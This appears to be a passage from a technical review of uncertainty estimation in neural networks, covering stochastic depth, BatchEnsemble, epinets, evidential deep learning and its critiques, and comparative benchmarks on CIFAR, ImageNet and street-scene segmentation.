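Layer disagreement has the best score in every case and needs only a single pass, but the comparison is not quite like for like. It ran on a forward-forward network, while the other two methods ran on a network trained by backpropagation, so the methods were ranking the errors of different models. The largest leads are on MT-A and MT-B, where the forward-forward network's error was about twice that of the backpropagation network. Some of that extra error probably comes from the coarse layers and would show up as disagreement with the finer ones. The test also measures only how well each method ranks errors, not whether its variance is the right size.

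### Monte Carlo stochastic depth

Stochastic depth is a training technique that skips random blocks of a residual network. Each block computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + b_l\, g_l(x_l)$$

where $b_l$ is 1 with a set probability and 0 otherwise. Monte Carlo stochastic depth keeps the skipping on at test time, runs the network repeatedly and measures the spread of the outputs, just as Monte Carlo dropout does with individual units.

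A depth uncertainty network (DUN) with 16 blocks can stop at 17 points, and one pass reaches all of them. If each block can instead be kept or skipped, there are 65,536 possible subnetworks. Skipping an early block changes the input to every later one, so each new subnetwork usually requires a new pass.

Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, argue that training with stochastic depth approximates Bayesian inference, using much the same reasoning as Gal and Ghahramani did for dropout. They compared the two methods, with 20 passes each, on three networks that locate and classify objects in photographs. Accuracy is the standard average precision for this task, and the last two columns give the area under the accuracy-rejection curve.

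| Detector | Accuracy, dropout | Accuracy, stochastic depth | ECE, dropout | ECE, stochastic depth | Rejection, dropout | Rejection, stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.266 | 0.213 | 0.247 | 0.680 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.505 | 0.496 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.668 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | 0.484 | 0.463 | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.726 | 0.784 |

On all three detectors, stochastic depth ranked mistakes better but was slightly less accurate. The ranking advantage is less certain than it looks, because Müller and colleagues picked the best configuration of each method using the same images on which they report results. The configurations they picked for two of the detectors also discard detections below different confidence thresholds, and they found that this threshold affects the results more than any other setting. On drawings, cartoons and other unusual images, the two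 methods behaved almost identically.

Antorán and colleagues included stochastic depth in their image experiments. On CIFAR-100, it had a slightly better negative log-likelihood than the DUN (1.108 against 1.182) and a similar error rate, but it required repeated forward passes.

### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, creates ensemble members by rescaling one shared weight matrix. If a layer has the matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, member $i$ has two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and uses the weights

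$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The matrix $r_i s_i^\top$ has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of each other. The network never has to build $W_i$, because the same result comes from scaling the input by $s_i$, applying $W$ and scaling the output by $r_i$.

With $W = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$, $r = (1,2)$ and $s = (1, 0.5)$, scaling the input $(1,2)$ elementwise by $s$ gives $(1,1)$, multiplying by $W$ gives $(3,7)$, and scaling elementwise by $r$ gives $(3,14)$.

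Compared with a deep ensemble, BatchEnsemble saves much more memory than computation. A layer with a 512 by 512 matrix has 262,144 weights. Four BatchEnsemble members add 4,096 numbers, or 1.6%, whereas a deep ensemble of four would need three more full matrices. To get all four predictions, the software puts four copies of the input in one batch, so a single pass still multiplies by $W$ four times. On hardware with spare capacity, this adds little delay.

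### Does BatchEnsemble behave like an ensemble?

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, asked how much BatchEnsemble's members differ. They first proved that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the sets of weights open to a deep ensemble. In the 512 by 512 example, a member has 1,024 parameters of its own instead of 262,144. The proof does not settle how much the members differ, because any method that shares weights has this property and small changes to weights can still change a network's predictions a great deal.

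Their experiments are more informative. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs with five random seeds and tested it on clean images, images with the strongest level of corruption, and SVHN. They measured disagreement as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the members' predictions, which equals the mutual information from the entropy decomposition when the members are weighted equally.

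| Measure | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| NLL, clean | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.152 | 0.230 |
| ECE, clean | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| Disagreement, clean | none | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| NLL, corrupted | 2.545 | 2.054 | 1.682 | 2.357 |
| ECE, corrupted | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 | 0.308 |
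| Disagreement, corrupted | none | 0.088 | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| AUROC, SVHN | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 | 0.888 |
| Disagreement, SVHN | none | 0.122 | 0.277 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble performs much like the single network on every measure of quality. The disagreement among its predictions rises from 0.002 to 0.010 on unfamiliar images, but remains about 28 times smaller than the deep ensemble's. Monte Carlo dropout, which also has only one set of weights, produced at least ten times as much disagreement as BatchEnsemble in all three tests.

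Zamyatin and colleagues then trained a small, fully connected BatchEnsemble with four members on handwritten digits and compared the members in pairs. They almost never predicted different classes, even on unfamiliar images, and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction. The members of a deep ensemble differed clearly in both respects.

These results conflict with the original BatchEnsemble paper, which reported larger gains. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale, because Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs. Antorán and colleagues also suspected that their DUN needed spare capacity on ImageNet, so larger networks may well support more diverse members. Neither BatchEnsemble study measured disagreement at the larger scale, and the 2026 experiments cover only image classification.

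### Epinets

An epinet, which Osband and colleagues proposed in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, leaves the main network alone and puts the variation in a small additional one. The small network takes the main network's features $\phi(x)$ and a random vector $z$, called the epistemic index, and its output is added to the main prediction:

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma(\phi(x), z)$$

Each value of $z$ acts as one ensemble member. The main network runs once per input, and only the small network runs again for each new $z$. If the main logit is 2.0, three draws of $z$ that add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.0 indicate low uncertainty, while draws that add 1.5, −2.0 and 0.5 indicate high uncertainty.

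The epinet has a fixed part with random weights and a learned part. On the training data, the learned part can cancel the fixed part's variation with $z$. Away from the data, training does not enforce this cancellation, so the variation remains. This addresses the weakness of DUNs and BatchEnsemble, whose training objectives include nothing that makes their members differ.

Osband and colleagues designed epinets mainly for joint predictions, which cover several outcomes at once. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, while another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. But the chance of heads on both of the next two tosses is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other, whose second toss always matches its first. Separate probabilities for each toss miss this difference, but a model can represent it by fixing $z$ across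 several predictions.

Müller and colleagues count epistemic neural networks among the single-pass methods and note that such methods need special losses or changes to the architecture. An epinet whose only information about the input is $\phi(x)$ is also vulnerable to feature collapse in the main network.

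## Networks that output their own evidence: evidential classification and regression

The entropy decomposition needs several predictions per input, but an ordinary network makes only one. Evidential deep learning instead trains a single network to output the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions. A wide distribution means that many different predictions are plausible, which is treated as epistemic uncertainty. The network can therefore estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in one forward pass.

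### Evidence for each class

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax with an activation such as ReLU, so that the network outputs a non-negative number $e_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. They call this number the evidence for the class and define

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

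The $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a density to every possible set of class probabilities. Its mean $\hat p$ is the prediction, and a larger total $S$ concentrates the distribution more tightly around that mean. With no evidence, the Dirichlet is uniform and the uncertainty $u$ is 1. The entropy decomposition also works with the Dirichlet in place of the ensemble members. The table shows three outputs for a three-class problem.

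| Parameters | Predicted probabilities | Uncertainty $u$ | Mutual information | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | one third each | 3/3 = 1 | 0.38 bits | unfamiliar |
| (10, 10, 10) | one third each | 3/30 = 0.1 | 0.05 bits | familiar but ambiguous |
| (28, 1, 1) | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 3/30 = 0.1 | 0.04 bits | familiar and clear |

A softmax layer could not tell the first two rows apart, because it outputs only the probabilities.

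The network has to learn these parameters from ordinary class labels. Sensoy and colleagues minimise the expected squared error between the label and class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. With $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, this works out as

$$\sum_k \left[(y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right]$$

The second term is the variance of the Dirichlet. It shrinks as $S$ grows, so extra evidence lowers the loss even when the prediction does not improve. For example, the outputs (1, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10) both give every class a probability of one third, but the first has a loss of 0.83 and the second a loss of 0.69.

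To counter this, they add a penalty for evidence for wrong classes. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform Dirichlet, calculated after resetting the correct class's parameter to 1. For (10, 10, 10) it is about 2.2, which at full weight raises the loss to 2.9 and makes (1, 1, 1) the better output. If the first class is correct, (28, 1, 1) has no penalty and a loss of 0.01. The weight of the penalty rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, because a strong penalty at the start could push the network to a uniform output on examples it would later have learned to classify.

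Sensoy and colleagues tested small networks on handwritten digits, where the evidential network's accuracy was 99.3%, the same as a deep ensemble's. On five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes it was 83%, against 79% for the ensemble and 84% for dropout. When they showed the networks letters instead of digits, and images from the other five CIFAR-10 classes, the evidential network's predictions had higher entropy than those of every competitor. A network that was unsure about everything would also do well on that comparison, because it covers only unfamiliar images. But accuracy on ordinary test images rose as the researchers rejected the more uncertain predictions, so the uncertainty score did carry information about mistakes.

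### Four outputs for regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, apply the same idea to continuous targets. A mean-variance network predicts one Gaussian for each input. Theirs predicts a distribution over Gaussians, using four outputs $\gamma$, $v$, $a$ and $b$:

$$y \sim \mathcal N(\mu, \sigma^2), \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\gamma, \frac{\sigma^2}{v}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(a, b)$$

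Here $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for an unknown variance, and the joint distribution of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ is called Normal-Inverse-Gamma. One can read $v$ and $2a$ as numbers of imaginary observations, $v$ of them supporting the mean and $2a$ supporting the variance. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the two uncertainties are

$$\underbrace{E[\sigma^2] = \frac{b}{a-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}}, \qquad \underbrace{\text{Var}[\mu] = \frac{b}{v(a-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

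With $v = 2$, $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, the aleatoric uncertainty is 4/2 = 2 and the epistemic uncertainty is 4/(2 × 2) = 1.

Averaging over all the Gaussians gives a Student-t distribution for the target, which resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails. Its centre is $\gamma$, its squared width is $b(1+v)/(va)$ and it has $2a$ degrees of freedom. In the example the squared width is 2 and the variance is 3, the sum of the two uncertainties. The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed target under this distribution plus a regulariser:

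$$L = -\log \text{St}\!\left(y;\, \gamma,\, \frac{b(1+v)}{va},\, 2a\right) + \lambda\,\lvert y-\gamma\rvert\,(2v + a)$$

The regulariser multiplies the error by the total evidence, so it penalises large evidence only where the prediction is wrong. In the example, an error of 2 gives a penalty of $2 \times 7 = 14$, times $\lambda$. Amini and colleagues report overconfident estimates at $\lambda = 0$ and inflated uncertainty when $\lambda$ is too high, and they name tuning $\lambda$ as one of the method's main limitations.

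On nine small regression datasets, the evidential network had the best negative log-likelihood or was statistically tied for it. On two of them, energy efficiency and power plant output, the ensemble of five networks was very slightly ahead. The evidential network took about 0.9 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 3.4 for the ensemble. In a larger test, the networks trained on more than 27,000 indoor images to estimate the distance to every point in a photograph. The evidential network's calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. On outdoor driving scenes, its uncertainty rose about as clearly as that of the competing methods.

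### Why labels do not teach epistemic uncertainty

In both methods the network learns its epistemic uncertainty by minimising a loss on observed labels. Bengs and colleagues use the example of a coin to argue that this cannot work.

A model can learn a coin's probability of heads because the tosses are samples drawn with that probability. A distribution over possible values of the probability, however, describes what the learner believes. The coin has one fixed probability, so nobody can observe samples from such a distribution, and there is no true answer to compare it with.

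Now suppose the loss is the average error of probabilities drawn from the learner's distribution. For the usual convex losses, such as squared error and log loss, a single draw has a higher loss on average than the mean of the distribution. The best distribution therefore puts all its mass on one value. It is the same spike at 0.7 after 7 heads in 10 tosses as after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. This effect lowered the loss of (10, 10, 10) above.

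A regulariser that pulls the distribution towards uniform prevents the spike, but its weight then determines the distribution's width. In ordinary Bayesian inference the prior counts once, and a growing dataset eventually outweighs it. The evidential loss adds the prior again for every training example, so the prior's relative influence does not shrink as the dataset grows.

The accompanying simulation supports only part of this argument. Bengs and colleagues tossed a fair coin and computed the entropy of the best distribution, on a scale from 0 bits for a spike to about 10 for the uniform distribution. After 1,000 tosses it was 4.9 bits with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 8.2 with $\lambda = 10$, so the regulariser matters a great deal. But at $\lambda = 1$ the entropy also fell steadily, from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 after 100,000. From 100 tosses upwards, the entropy depended almost entirely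 on the number of tosses divided by $\lambda$. One would expect this if the simulation counted the regulariser once for the whole dataset, like a Bayesian prior, rather than once per example.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, settle the question with an exact formula. It applies when the loss is the expected log loss plus $\lambda$ times the divergence from the uniform Dirichlet. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best output is

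$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \frac{\eta_k(x)}{\lambda}$$

where $\eta_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$. The number of training examples does not appear. If the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and $\lambda = 0.1$, the output is (9, 2, 2) and $u$ is 3/13 = 0.23. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the output is (81, 11, 11) and $u$ is 0.03. More data bring the network closer to these values but do not change them.

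The setting of $\lambda$ also affects the aleatoric estimate, which should depend only on the data. Shen and colleagues confirmed both effects in experiments. Test accuracy rose as they trained on larger samples, but the mutual information stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed when they varied $\lambda$.

They also corrected an error in the proofs of two of the three theorems in Bengs and colleagues' paper, which set the differential entropy of a spike to zero when it is minus infinity. After the correction, the theorem about small values of $\lambda$ no longer holds. The other theorem, that a large $\lambda$ keeps the distribution from narrowing to a spike, is true for every positive $\lambda$, as the formula shows.

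The loss of Sensoy and colleagues differs from the formula because it uses squared error and exempts the correct class from the penalty. For an input whose label is certain, this loss keeps falling as the evidence for the correct class grows, so its minimum is again the spike, with zero uncertainty, whatever the size of the dataset.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing evidential uncertainty with the spread of predictions obtained by drawing new datasets of the same size and retraining on each. For a fair coin, the estimated probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.16 after 10 tosses and 0.016 after 1,000. An evidential learner with $\lambda = 0.1$ outputs parameters of about (6, 6), which give a standard deviation of 0.14 in both cases. This is roughly right for 10 tosses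 but about nine times too wide for 1,000. The paper concludes that evidential uncertainty has at most a relative meaning.

### An undetermined parameter in the regression loss

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) shows another flaw in the regression method from the formula for its loss. The likelihood depends on $v$ and $b$ only through the squared width $b(1+v)/(va)$, so different pairs that give the same width fit the data equally well.

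| Outputs | Squared width | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v = 2$, $a = 3$, $b = 4$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $v = 0.5$, $a = 3$, $b = 2$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both rows give the same distribution for the target, so no observation could distinguish them, yet the values of the two uncertainties are swapped. The regulariser distinguishes the rows only because it penalises evidence, which gives the second row a lower loss at any input with some error. The loss keeps falling as $v$ shrinks and reaches its minimum at $v = 0$, regardless of the data.

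The method still gives sensible-looking results in practice, with high epistemic uncertainty where training data are missing. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 noisy points from a cubic curve. Early in training, the regulariser quickly lowers $v$ in regions where errors are large. As the fit improves, this effect weakens, and $v$ stops falling long before it reaches zero. The final $v$ therefore mostly reflects how slowly the network fitted each region. This is a plausible indicator of difficulty, but it depends on the optimiser and the training time, and its numerical value has no statistical meaning.

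The aleatoric estimate was also wrong, peaking at about 0.7 when the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, so Meinert and colleagues recommend using that width as the aleatoric uncertainty and $1/\sqrt v$ as the epistemic uncertainty.

Their change did not fix the method on the depth task, where $1/\sqrt v$ was less useful than the original epistemic score. That score was nearly equal to the Student-t width. A network trained with an ordinary Gaussian likelihood loss gave a standard deviation that also separated indoor from outdoor scenes. Longer training improved the separation but worsened calibration. Much of the evidential network's success on this task may therefore come from what a mean-variance network already provides.

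### Attempts to repair the training

Several later papers keep the evidential framework and try to improve its training. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) finds that the gradient of the regression loss shrinks to zero for examples with very high uncertainty, so the network stops learning from them. It adds a regulariser that restores the gradient. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) also studies training dynamics and treats the reliability of the uncertainty as a separate question. A better gradient may well improve predictions, but it doesn't determine $v$ or make uncertainty fall with more data.

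*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) is a more direct defence. It replaces the heuristic penalty with a classification objective derived from variational inference, a standard way to approximate Bayesian posteriors. It also proves a bound on the error on new data, and this bound is smallest when the Dirichlet parameter is the evidence plus one. In experiments on standard and medical images, the resulting method clearly outperforms earlier evidential methods. But a variational derivation does not by itself answer the objection, because Shen and colleagues showed that an earlier variational loss has the fixed target given above.

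As a remedy, Shen and colleagues propose giving the network a real distribution to learn. They train several classifiers on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This spread shrinks as data accumulate, and the final network's uncertainty shrank too. The distilled networks outperformed the other evidential methods at detecting OOD inputs and misclassifications, most clearly on CIFAR-100. Like any distilled ensemble, the method requires several training runs.

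### Tying evidence to the training features

Shen and colleagues' formula for the best output applies only to inputs like those in the training set. The basic loss doesn't constrain the evidence on unfamiliar inputs, so the amount of evidence there depends on how the network extrapolates. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) illustrates this with the two-moons data, where the evidential network was uncertain mainly along the class boundary, much like a softmax network, and confident far from both crescents.

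Posterior Networks, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann proposed in 2020, address this by computing the evidence from a density estimate. If $N_k$ is the number of training examples of class $k$ and $p(z \mid k)$ is the estimated density of that class at the feature vector $z$, the output is

$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\, p(z \mid k)$$

With 5,000 examples and a density of 0.002, the evidence is 10. With a density of a billionth, the evidence is practically zero and the output returns to the uniform Dirichlet. The training loss is one of those that Shen and colleagues analysed, so it pulls the total evidence on familiar inputs towards $1/\lambda$, even though evidence in the formula is proportional to the number of examples. The density mainly affects the output away from the data. Like every density method, this one depends on features that have not collapsed.

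Yoon and Kim's own method, DAEDL, leaves the density out of training and applies it at prediction time. They train the network with the loss of Sensoy and colleagues, but with $\alpha_k = e^{f_k}$, where $f_k$ is the logit, in place of the evidence plus one. Then they fit one Gaussian per class to the features, as DDU does, and rescale the log density to a number $s$ between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the training set. The prediction uses

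$$\alpha_k = e^{s f_k}$$

For logits of (5, 1, 0), a value of $s = 1$ gives parameters of about (148, 2.7, 1) and a probability of 0.98 for the first class. At $s = 0.5$ the parameters are (12.2, 1.6, 1) and the probability is 0.82. At $s = 0$ all three parameters are 1 and the prediction is uniform. Any input with a lower density than every training image gets $s = 0$, so the score cannot rank these inputs against each other.

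With networks trained on CIFAR-10, DAEDL detected SVHN images with an AUPR of 0.855, compared with 0.791 for the plain evidential network and 0.777 for a Posterior Network. (Yoon and Kim treat the CIFAR-10 images as the positive class.) DAEDL also classified CIFAR-10 images more accurately than the plain evidential network, at 91.1% compared with 83.6%. In the ablation, the new formula for $\alpha_k$ improved accuracy but hardly changed detection, and most of the gain in detection came from the density.

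Yoon and Kim prove that DAEDL's uncertainty grows with distance in the input space if the network has residual blocks, but their CIFAR-10 experiments use VGG-16, which has none, so the proof does not cover them. They compared DAEDL with dropout and other evidential methods, but not with DDU or an ensemble, so their results do not show whether the Dirichlet output adds anything to the feature density. Shen and colleagues tested Posterior Networks and a successor and found no clear advantage over an evidential network without a density model. They also observed that the density models these methods use can struggle even with a moderate number of dimensions. Work on the approach continues, for example in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026).

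### Useful as a ranking

Critics of evidential methods mostly accept that evidential scores can be useful. Shen and colleagues attribute this to training, which raises the total evidence to about $1/\lambda$ on familiar inputs, so a low total is a sign of an unfamiliar one. Energy-based detectors, an established type of OOD detector, use the sum of the exponentiated logits in the same way. The score $K/(K + \sum_k e^{f_k})$ that Liu and colleagues applied to SNGP also uses this sum, and it is identical to $u$ when the evidence is $e^{f_k}$. Consistent with this explanation, smaller values of $\lambda$, which widen the possible gap in total evidence between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, always improved detection in Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

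Detection depends only on the order of the scores. If a hospital sends the most uncertain 5% of scans to a radiologist, doubling every score doesn't change which scans are sent. Meinert and colleagues defend evidential regression on these grounds, as a valuable heuristic where high uncertainty means handing the decision to a person, particularly as it needs no OOD examples for training. The defence fails where the size of the uncertainty matters, as in expected improvement, because in evidential regression the scale comes from $\lambda$ or from the speed of training.

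## Independent comparisons in classification

Most of the results so far come from the inventors of the methods, who also chose the datasets, networks and competing methods. Three larger benchmarks of classifiers provide a check, although two of them are not fully independent. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, published in 2022 by Postels, Segù and colleagues, mostly at ETH Zurich, tests Postels' own method, MIR, among others. Hofman and colleagues, mostly at LMU Munich, compared 23 methods, including some that members of the group invented. Mucsányi and colleagues, in Tübingen, reimplemented 19 published methods.

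| Study | Data | Network | Choice of settings | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postels and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, street scenes | ResNet, trained from scratch on CIFAR | lowest loss on held-out images | 5 |
| Mucsányi and colleagues | ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | pretrained ResNet-50, Wide ResNet | separate search for each method | 5 |
| Hofman and colleagues | ImageNet, CIFAR-10, two tables of numerical data | pretrained ResNet-50, ResNet-18 from scratch, small network | mostly copied from the original papers | 3 |

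The choice of settings matters as much as the choice of data. Copying settings from the original papers makes a comparison easy to reproduce, but a value that suited a Wide ResNet may not suit a ResNet-18. The same issue arises in the comparisons published with new methods. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) proposes a network whose units switch at random between two activation functions, and compares five passes through it with DDU, Laplace and a five-member ensemble. Using the same data, backbone and training schedule for every method removes one source of bias, but a schedule that suits an ordinary network may not suit one with spectral normalisation.

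### Ranking mistakes on corrupted images

Earlier papers on single-model methods mostly tested OOD detection. Postels and colleagues argue that good OOD detection need not reflect how well the classifier performs, since a separate model trained without access to the classifier could also tell photographs from house numbers. They therefore tested whether uncertainty separates a network's correct predictions from its incorrect ones as input quality worsens.

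Their measure sorts $N$ predictions from the least to the most uncertain. Let $F(q)$ be the accuracy on the least uncertain fraction $q$, and $F_R(q)$ the accuracy when the order is random, which on average is the overall accuracy. The area under the lift curve is

$$\text{AULC} = -1 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{F(q_i)}{F_R(q_i)}, \qquad q_i = \frac{i}{N}$$

Dividing this by the value for a perfect ordering gives the relative area, rAULC. It is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for a random one and negative when the network assigns higher certainty to its mistakes than to its correct answers.

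Suppose a network gets three of four answers right. A perfect uncertainty score ranks the wrong answer as the least certain, so the accuracies over the one, two, three and four most certain answers are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75. Their average divided by the overall accuracy of 0.75 is 1.25, and subtracting 1 gives an AULC of 0.25. If the wrong answer is ranked third instead, the accuracies are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, and the AULC is 0.14. Dividing this by the perfect score's AULC gives an rAULC of 0.56.

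Postels and colleagues call this property calibration, but it concerns only the order of the scores. They could not use ECE because most of the methods do not express uncertainty as a probability. DDU, for example, uses feature density.

The corrupted test sets contain the CIFAR test images with 15 types of corruption applied at five strengths. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and the ranking measures on the corrupted sets.

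| Method | Clean accuracy | AUROC for mistakes, CIFAR-10 | rAULC, CIFAR-10 | rAULC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 88.2% | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.596 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.5% | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble of ten | 91.0% | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.623 |
| DUQ | 86.0% | 0.773 | 0.614 | did not converge |
| Posterior Network | 88.2% | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.603 |
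| DDU | 88.4% | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.339 |

Dropout and the ensemble were clearly best. SNGP was the only single-pass method that beat softmax entropy on every measure, and DDU was far behind it. Postels and colleagues attribute the pattern to SNGP's score coming from its predictions, whereas DDU's depends only on where the features lie. Features contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to whether the prediction is correct. For example, a truck in an unusual colour may land in a sparse region of feature space and still be easy to classify, while a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog may land in a dense one.

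The test puts DDU at a disadvantage, because Mukhoti and colleagues never intended the density to find mistakes on its own. They use it to reject unfamiliar inputs and rely on softmax entropy for the rest. When Hofman and colleagues ranked DDU's predictions by entropy on clean CIFAR-10 images, the area under its accuracy-rejection curve was 0.995, compared with 0.993 for an ordinary network and 0.997 for an ensemble of ten. On ImageNet, DDU reached 0.928, the ordinary network 0.927 and the ensemble 0.935. DDU therefore ranks mistakes about as well as an ordinary network if the user ranks by entropy rather than density.

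The networks in the 2022 study were also weak. Its ordinary classifier reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it made about three times as many mistakes as the classifier in the DDU paper, which reached 96%. It is unclear whether the study's CIFAR results came from ResNet-50, as stated in the main text, or ResNet-18, as stated in the appendix.

### The same task on ImageNet

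On ImageNet, the methods barely differ. Mucsányi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 epochs with each method and measured the AUROC for separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. Most methods scored within 0.014 of the ordinary network. Results were similar for the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, where all but one method scored above 0.91 and only a few beat the ordinary network.

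They also found that uncertainty estimates hold up better on the larger dataset. As they corrupted ImageNet images more strongly, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for detecting mistakes hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, both fell. They suspect the estimates held up on ImageNet because its images are more varied. The methods also ranked differently on the two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.5 or less on nine of the 13 tasks. CIFAR-10 results are therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for large photographs.

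In the mistake-spotting test, evidential classifiers and Posterior Networks did considerably better than the other methods. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, the same two were among the worst at selective prediction on ImageNet, with areas under the accuracy-rejection curve of 0.907 and 0.879. Both results can hold because AUROC, the measure used for mistake-spotting, depends only on how well a network's uncertainty separates its mistakes from its correct answers, while the area also depends on accuracy. A network that is 70% accurate and separates them perfectly has an AUROC of 1 and an area of about 0.95. A network that is 95% accurate and ranks its answers at random also has an area of 0.95, but its AUROC is 0.5. Mucsányi and colleagues found that evidential methods trade accuracy for better uncertainty estimates, and lose their advantage when they must match the accuracy of the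 other methods.

Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation had much lower ECE than the ordinary network, meaning that their probabilities matched the observed accuracy more closely. Neither was better than the ordinary network at giving mistakes lower confidence than correct predictions. Both methods use held-out images to adjust their probabilities, so part of their advantage comes from extra data.

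### Street scenes

Postels and colleagues also tested the methods on semantic segmentation, using corrupted photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, and images from the driving simulator CARLA. After training on midday scenes in the simulator, they lowered the sun step by step until night and, separately, increased the rain. The table shows the rAULC over all pixels.

| Method | Corrupted Cityscapes | Simulator |
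|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.737 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.785 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.751 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.759 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.542 | −0.038 |

SNGP scales to this task without losing accuracy, but its advantage over softmax entropy disappears in the simulator. According to the paper's text, SNGP consistently beats the softmax, but the paper's figures show SNGP marginally behind in the simulator. No other method beat the plain softmax on this measure in the simulator either. DDU's density was no better than a random order, and DUQ did not converge.

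In one example from the simulator, with the sun below the horizon, every model labelled the whole sky as a building. The softmax model was the most confident in this error, with high uncertainty only along the edges of objects. Dropout, SNGP and MIR gave the wrongly labelled areas higher uncertainty. The softmax model's overall score is good despite such errors because it averages over all pixels and lighting conditions.

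### Detecting unfamiliar images

DUQ, SNGP and DDU were the most promising for OOD detection, and Hofman and colleagues provide the most recent large test of that task. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD value is the average AUROC over handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and photographs of places. For ImageNet, the near-OOD images come from two collections of objects outside its categories. People checked each image in one of these, NINCO, to make sure it shows no ImageNet object. The far-OOD images show textures, plants and animals.

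| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | not reported | not reported |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
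| Evidential classifier | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior Network | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

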